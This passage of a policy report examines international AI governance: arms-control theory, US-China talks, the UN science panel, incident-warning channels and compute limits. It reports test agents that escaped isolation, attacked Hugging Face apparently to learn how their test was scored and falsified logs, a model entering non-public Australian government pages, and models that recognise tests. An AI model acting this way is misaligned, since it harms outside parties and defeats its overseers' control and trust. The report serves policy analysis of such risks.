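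These cases support the theory fairly well, although they can't show how often the trade-off was decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, but other causes may have kept some of them going. The Soviet change of mind in the 1980s was also partly political, because Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

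A large AI data centre is hard to hide and slow to build, but inspectors would have to look inside to learn its purpose, which could expose both a company's trade secrets and a state's military plans. In the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that monitoring one exposes the other. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones.

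An independent inspector could in principle ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust it, and in Iraq the CIA penetrated the UN's inspection teams.

### When mistrust is the only obstacle

Some rivalries are stag hunts rather than prisoner's dilemmas. In a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts. Either can leave to catch a hare alone, but a hare is worth less than a share of the stag, so each hunter leaves only if he fears that the other will.

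In terms of the earlier game, T is now lower than R. The right side of the condition is therefore negative, and restraint is the better choice even if nobody can detect cheating, as long as each side expects the other to comply. How confident a state must be depends on its payoff if it complies while its rival races, which the condition doesn't include. Suppose that R = 3, T = 2 and P = 1, and that this payoff is 0. The state should comply if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If being left behind would be much worse, with a payoff of −8, it needs to be 90% sure, so a state that fears disaster may race even though it would prefer not to.

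In a stag hunt, reassurance can be enough to secure cooperation, and talks or early warnings may provide it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that feels reassured has an even better opportunity to cheat, so an agreement needs ways to detect and penalize cheating. Kreps cites the political scientist Robert Jervis to explain why governments struggle to tell which game they are in. When a state can't distinguish a rival's defensive measures from offensive ones, it assumes the worst and arms, and its rival does the same.

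The United States and China probably face two kinds of cooperation problem. Neither gains if terrorists obtain a model that helps them make a pathogen, and Brundage argues that neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. Mistrust may be the main obstacle to cooperation on these risks. Competition for the lead in computing power and frontier models looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma, because each government would like the other to slow down while it continues.

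### What governments say they want

The US government rejects most international constraints on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that his country opposed "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that governance should be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He said that rules aimed at speculative risks protect established firms and shut developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety could become a tool of tyranny. He compared AI with nuclear power, whose promise he believed the world had left unrealised for decades.

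The administration also worries about who would write the rules. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

In terms of the game, much of this argument is that restraint is worth less than racing because it would sacrifice growth. That is a serious objection to broad regulation by an international body, but it is less persuasive against a narrow reciprocal limit, which might sacrifice little growth and would also bind China. American officials have left some room for such a limit. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that coordination might help with cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, though Nextgov reported that the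 administration had not decided how to proceed.

By November, US officials were going further with China than with the UN. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the new dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them. He called the subject superintelligence, the US government's current term for AI in general. Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that month, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but added that "we have to watch it".

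In May 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China and the United States should work together on both AI development and governance, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In November Xi Jinping told Trump that they should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Beijing also sees governance through the UN as a way to blunt American leadership and gain influence. China also wants chips, and the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warm welcome for Trump in Shenzhen as an attempt to slow new US export controls.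 Beijing would have good reason to distrust an AI limit that left those controls in place.

The European Union accepts international rules more readily. In February 2025 it signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which called for safe and trustworthy AI, a narrower digital divide and better-coordinated international governance. China, India, Brazil, Kenya and the African Union Commission also signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The EU also wants to compete, and at the same summit Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the AI race was far from over and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment.

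For many developing countries, access to AI matters at least as much as limits on it, though they don't all want the same thing. India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Common Dreams reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the declaration. Kratsios offered developing countries at the summit finance for American AI systems and volunteers to help install them, without asking them to join any global body. An international regime that offered them only restrictions would have trouble competing with that offer.

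## Sharing evidence and warning of incidents

Governments that reject limits on AI can still share what they know about it. They give up much less by sharing information than by accepting limits, and the United States and China both agreed to some sharing in 2026. How quickly governments need to share information depends on its purpose. A scientific assessment can take a year to write, whereas a warning about a runaway agent may be useless after an hour. Advice on making AI safer is less urgent, but a government may fear that giving it will reveal how its own systems work.

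### The UN panel and the Geneva meeting

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres invited candidates and proposed forty, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research and do no experiments of their own. They publish a report each year, along with short briefs on fast-moving subjects.

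The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after it first met. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate AI well but may be too late to act by the time that evidence is clear. For example, evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems is growing, but nobody can yet say how often it would lead to serious harm. The panel's method makes the dilemma worse, because a body that summarises existing research will usually be some way behind the companies that build the models.

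Five days after publication, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July. The UN intended the report to be their common scientific starting point. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador and co-chair of the Dialogue, called it the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The General Assembly had given the Dialogue no power to negotiate binding rules, so the report's findings could inform the discussion but not lead directly to a decision. Her co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said beforehand that developing countries were worried about falling too far behind to catch up, so the part of the report about access was probably the most pressing for many of the governments there.

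### Independence and political backing

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the obvious model for such a panel, but its procedure is too slow for AI. Governments help to choose the questions that the IPCC examines, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists keep control of the assessment. A government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to dismiss the findings later. But each cycle takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The software tasks that AI agents can complete will double in length at least ten times during a six-year cycle if progress continues at the pace the UN panel estimates.

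Governments therefore have much less control over the AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes how this happened in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence, and the panel became formally independent of governments, companies and the UN itself.

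Almost everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's forty members work mainly for big American ones. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of the companies' influence. But four members cannot outvote the other thirty-six, and without anyone from industry the panel would know less about systems whose details companies keep private. The more serious weakness is that the founding resolution did not settle how the panel would write its own rules. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments decide its rules, including those on conflicts of interest, in a full assembly.

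The *International AI Safety Report* is a compromise between these designs. It grew out of Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contribute. Some thirty governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers agriculture, culture and the economy, and answers to the whole UN membership. Because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and both review much of the same research, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

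Independence was probably the right choice for the panel because AI changes so quickly. The drawback is that no government has endorsed its findings, and the United States, which has by far the most AI computing power, voted against its membership. The panel can tell a small country what the published evidence shows, but it is unlikely to settle a dispute between the United States and China about what a particular model has just done.

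### How Cold War rivals warned each other

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, known as the "hotline". It used teleprinters rather than telephones, because written messages leave time for translation and are harder to misunderstand. Operators tested it every hour.

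The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel called an error, and the United States sent aircraft towards the scene. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was entering the war.

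The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years and had sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other, to stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships, and to use agreed signals. The agreement did not restrict how many ships either side had or where they sailed. Officers met nearly every year to review complaints, so the people who would handle a dangerous encounter already knew their counterparts. Some serious trouble continued, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

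A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety, the government concerned must immediately notify the countries at risk and the IAEA of the accident's time, place and nature. Every party must also keep a contact point available around the clock. Governments may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

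Leaders can use a hotline for anything that worries them, so it needs no definition of an incident. The convention does need one, but radiation is hard to hide. A government that conceals a large release should expect its neighbours to find out within days, which gives it a reason to be honest. AI has no equivalent of fallout, so an intrusion by a runaway agent may look to the victim like any other hacking, and the government responsible may hope that nobody will trace it. A notification rule for AI would have to depend more on trust, or on a common interest in containing the damage.

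### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The existing hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate defence line require 48 hours' notice. China left that line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again during the balloon dispute of 2023.

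After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the Chinese and US governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised talks within four to eight weeks on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials in Washington and analysts in China with its skill at finding software flaws, and Elmgren and Koh think it helped bring the two sides' views of the danger closer together. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

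At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, start a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let either side report serious incidents directly, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was working yet. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

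Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to Rediff, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions. Neither that account nor the one in Global Times (2026) mentions the opening of the channel. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing had objected. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. As of late November 2026, the two countries had promised to warn each other but had not published a procedure for doing so.

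Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on for now, VOA reports. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes each side wary of helping the other. Elmgren and Koh are more optimistic about a modest channel that is voluntary, carries only technical facts and is used regularly between emergencies. The State Department could run the American end with CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, and the foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding a standing forum, modelled on a maritime one between the American and Chinese armed forces, in which officials agree on definitions before incidents occur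 and review the incidents afterwards.

Elmgren and Koh choose civilian agencies because military contacts are usually among the first that Beijing suspends in a dispute. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline instead, because automated cyber exchanges between the armed forces could escalate too fast for people to intervene, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. There is a good case for having both. Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile attacks by a state through other channels, but at the start of a crisis, officials may be calling because they don't know whether an attack was deliberate. The civilian regulator they call may not know either, if its own armed forces keep their operations secret.

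### The breach of Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows what such a channel would have to handle. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

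The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

Both companies were American, so nobody had to call Beijing, and the channel for doing so did not yet exist. If the agents had broken into a similar site in China, OpenAI would have had to tell an American agency. That agency would have told its Chinese counterpart, which would have warned the site and any others at risk. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. On the July timetable, American officials could have denied ordering the attack, but they could not have said who had done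 it until at least a week after it ended.

Information could have travelled faster in the opposite direction, since the victim noticed the intrusion first. A channel for questions as well as admissions of responsibility would have let Chinese officials send technical details to US officials, who could have asked American developers to check their agents. Both sides would have to avoid treating questions as accusations, which is easier for officials who already talk every month.

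The threshold for a call also makes a large difference. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, which uses eight checks to decide whether to escalate an incident, issue an alert or discard it. The first checks establish whether AI was a cause and exclude matters such as military use. The next triggers immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, if the incident involves AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or the developer's loss of control. Otherwise, the later checks assess whether the incident is part of a wider pattern, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, and whether it is spreading across borders. A near miss can lead to an alert if it reveals a danger that other developers share.

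Other proposals are looser. Triolo expects that one trigger could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response.

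| Proposed threshold | Would the July breach have met it? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent (Triolo, in VOA) | Yes, on the first day |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan, in VOA) | Probably not |
| Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Doubtful |
| Loss of developer control, even without confirmed harm (Gomez and colleagues) | Yes, if hundreds of agents attacking an outside company counts as loss of control |

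Loss of control is the best of these triggers for such a case. Triolo's trigger would probably produce many calls about trivial intrusions, and officials who receive too many will stop paying attention. The two triggers that depend on the scale of the danger would not have prompted a call, even though hundreds of agents worked together against an outside company. But even the best trigger works only when somebody knows that an incident has met it. The agents were out of OpenAI's control on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until nine days later.

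Domestic reporting laws have a similar gap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, generally gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident. It counts the theft of model weights as such an incident only if the theft results in death or injury. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado argue that such a rule will miss serious cases, because the developer that discovers a theft will rarely see what the thieves do next. By the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to contain it.

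A channel between only Washington and Beijing would also have missed an incident that did cross a border. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The 1986 convention, by contrast, protects any member that an accident might affect. Starting with two countries is sensible, since they build most of the frontier models and can agree on procedures sooner than a larger group could. But if the channel stays bilateral, most potential victims will depend on a company or a foreign government choosing to tell them.

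### Sharing safety techniques with a rival

A warning is most useful to a government that knows how to respond, and sometimes the best advice will come from a rival. A 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, summarised by Hatz, examined when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most. Sharing a complex safeguard requires close technical cooperation, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information.

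The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s American officials described the idea in public, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt it. The Soviet Union could develop its own locks from the general idea without the United States revealing any weapon's design. Chinese scientists sought help with such locks in the 1990s, but the United States refused. By then American engineers were building the locks deep inside the warhead, so detailed advice could have revealed much about the warhead itself.

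Countries have cooperated on more complex safeguards when their relations were good enough. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American laboratories helped Russia guard and account for its nuclear material. This took years of visits and training, and Russia still restricted American access to its most sensitive weapons plants.

Some AI safeguards are easy to share. One lesson from the Hugging Face breach is that developers should store activity logs where agents cannot alter them, and OpenAI could explain this to a Chinese laboratory without revealing anything about its models. Advice on protecting model weights from professional hackers is much harder to share, because the adviser would need to know the layout of the owner's network, and the owner may fear hackers from the adviser's own state most.

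The methods for testing models before release, which Bessent wants to discuss with China, fall somewhere between these. Two governments can compare ways of checking whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Some countries, though not China, can already do this through the network of national institutes that test AI. Test results are more sensitive because they show how capable a country's models are. For biological weapons, even the test questions can be dangerous, since a good set shows which steps a weapon-maker would find hardest.

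Sharing techniques for controlling AI agents poses a further problem that sharing nuclear locks did not pose to the same degree. A technique that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and possibly a better weapon. An American official could reasonably want Chinese agents to stay under control and still hesitate to make them more useful. The official would hesitate least to share techniques that contain an agent without improving it, such as isolating it from the internet during tests or shutting it down when it leaves its assigned task. These techniques are therefore the most promising place for the two governments to start.

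## Setting limits on dangerous AI development

Unlike shared advice on containment, a limit restricts what governments may build, so negotiators have to agree on exactly what it forbids. They could restrict the compute used in training, the capabilities of finished models or certain kinds of research, or they could require developers to produce evidence of safety in advance. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines a cap on training compute with controls on research, because AI could keep improving through more compute or further research alone.

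### Limits on training compute

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it. The usual formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software works out how to adjust it, which gives the 6. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

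6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Some laws already use compute thresholds, but crossing one triggers duties rather than a ban. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

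A compute limit catches the most capable models fairly well because most progress at the frontier comes from larger training runs, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). It also applies before training, when a government can still stop the model from being built. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities in advance.

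The limit on training compute does not account for differences in skill between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. The limit also does not account for improvements from giving a finished model more computing power to work on a problem. It also stops large models with no dangerous purpose, since the same formula applies to a model that translates novels and one that writes cyberattacks.

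### How efficiency gains erode a threshold

Developers keep learning to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C FLOP today will need C/gᵗ FLOP after t years. For example, a dangerous capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP now would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years if g is 3, or about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP if g is 6.

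Estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year (plausible range about 1.8 to 6.3). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about sixfold for modern models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more.

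MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It measures how quickly later models match a capability that an earlier model reached, which is the right quantity for judging a threshold. But the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for different capability levels, so it is better treated as a warning than as a forecast.

The table applies three of these rates to the same capability. MIRI would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave those below 10²² unmonitored.

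| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | Time until a run falls below 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until it falls below 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 7 months | 20 months |

These rates may overstate the erosion under an actual cap, because developers achieved them while their training runs were growing. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many improvements help mainly at large scale. An earlier study estimated 22,000-fold progress over a decade, but the gain may have been only 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that, if progress depends on scale like this, capabilities would eventually stagnate once compute stopped growing. But developers under a cap would have a strong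 reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Nobody has observed a frontier industry under such a cap, so any estimate of how fast the threshold would erode is a guess.

Governments can lower the compute threshold, but only up to a point. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that small, unmonitored clusters of chips could eventually train a dangerous model. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, limits on compute would probably be unworkable.

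### Limits on capabilities, research or evidence of safety

A limit on capabilities targets the danger more directly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests restricting AI that can copy itself unaided, do a large fraction of today's mental work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level of skill. Such a rule would cover small but unusually dangerous models and exempt large harmless ones. But tests can detect a forbidden ability only after a model has some of it, and by then somebody may steal the model. Some models also recognise tests, so a reassuring result may be unreliable. The rule would also stop any useful work that needs the same skill. A strict limit on finding software flaws, for example, would have denied Mozilla much of the AI help it received in repairing Firefox.

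Controls on research can slow the efficiency gains that make a compute threshold less effective over time. They miss secret work, which may need little more than a few researchers and a modest number of chips, and they come too late for ideas already published. They also affect harmless projects, since a method that cuts the compute needed to train a dangerous model to a tenth might do the same for a hospital's model.

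Governments could instead require developers to show that a system is safe before they train or release it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. This covers dangers unrelated to a system's size, and makes the people who know the system best responsible for proving it safe. But it is hard to decide what evidence is enough. Finke describes an experiment in which well-paid testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did so within five days in an open challenge. A strict standard would therefore stop nearly all frontier work for now, including useful work, while under a lenient one regulators could approve a system that outsiders break within a week.

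### MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI wants to postpone superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the thresholds of the original draft:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
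| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Running existing models | Allowed, on monitored chips in larger clusters |
| Research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Banned or supervised |
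| Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation | Allowed |

Existing models would have a separate limit because the coalition could not recall those with public weights, but could try to prevent large improvements to them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many are public. For medium-sized training runs, developers would submit their code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. The coalition could also grant exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

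The lowest threshold is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster would therefore be too slow for a banned training run, at least with 2025 chips.

The main threshold is much stricter. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have exceeded it. The largest training runs today use at least a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because they want a safety margin in case algorithms improve. They cite the 1922 naval treaty, which required the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have.

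The research controls are the most unusual part of the plan, and the authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They assume that efficiency triples each year, so inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large as the year before. A sudden advance could shrink that size even faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The controls would also cover research on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread training over many sites, so they would affect many organizations besides the leading AI companies.

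Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that an authoritarian government could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They think the present course is worse, because superintelligence could give that much power to between one and ten people.

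Their argument depends heavily on the size of the danger. They report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they argue that no other industry would be allowed to take such a risk. If that figure is roughly right, the drawbacks of a halt look acceptable. But the figure is a judgement, and a government that thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller has little reason to accept a halt lasting decades. A halt could also slow safety research, because some problems may appear only in stronger models. The agreement allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but those would help only if the coalition let somebody train the stronger models.

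The procedure for changing the thresholds also has a weakness. The head of the coalition's technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. The Montreal Protocol on ozone also lets its members tighten some controls without a new treaty, but under this procedure either government could let the limit erode by refusing to update it.

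### Calls to slow the pace

In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. As Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. The letter is easy to sign because it calls for the ability to slow down without specifying when anyone should use it. Fist and Khan reasonably ask what "pacing" means, since a rival cannot check a promise to slow down until the term is defined.

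In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators could give governments better evidence about new models, but they would slow development only if companies had to act on their findings.

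A slowdown by American companies alone would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Amodei's third step, cooperation between governments, therefore matters most, but it got a poor reception in Beijing. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the state newspaper China Daily called the appeals from Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. China has an interest in that reading, but an agreement that froze today's positions would favour the United States.

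Chinese officials still take some of the dangers seriously. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival if it began to improve explosively. The journal did not call for a slowdown. A few days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but China's record of the meeting gives little more detail.

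### Red lines or graded responses

A red line forbids a particular use or behaviour of AI without restricting other AI development. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. The suggested red lines included bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on AI that copies itself without human approval. As of late November 2026, governments had announced no such agreement.

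In a separate statement from late 2025, tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely (cited in the 2026 version of Scher and colleagues' paper). The ban would go further than the red lines, which would mostly restrict what AI does, because it would stop developers from building one kind of system.

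Red lines are easy to explain, and clear breaches are easier to punish. But a fixed line for AI can quickly become outdated. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, therefore wants responses that change as the risk changes. His institute is linked to the Ministry of State Security, so the idea deserves attention even though it is not official policy.

According to 최 in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, Liu made the proposal soon after Trump and Xi's September summit. He wants the United States and China to agree on what counts as dangerous autonomy, which model behaviour is a security incident, and when rising risk should make developers slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its core technology or change its industrial policy. They could continue to compete, even more intensely, while maintaining this minimum of cooperation.

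Liu's scheme is more promising than Beijing's public reaction to the American appeals, because Liu at least allows that training might have to stop. It would also be easier to update than a fixed line. But each step needs a trigger that both governments recognise. For example, an agent working alone for a week might require a notification, while an agent copying itself to an outside server might require a pause. The two governments would have to negotiate several lines instead of one, and a state that wanted to keep training could argue that its case belonged on the lower step.

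### When to relax the limits

Governments will be more willing to accept a limit if they know how it can end. Finke examined earlier agreements on arms and the environment and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke's scheme assumes that NATO members and China cap training compute, then raise the cap in stages when they meet agreed conditions.

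Every condition that Finke considers for lifting the limits has a drawback. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive while the danger remains, and companies could use the waiting time to prepare for a new race. A long period without AI accidents shows little about how unrestricted systems would behave, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident deliberately. Evidence of progress in safety research and social preparedness would be a more accurate test, but researchers have not agreed on how much progress is enough, and governments may dislike letting an expert panel decide for them.

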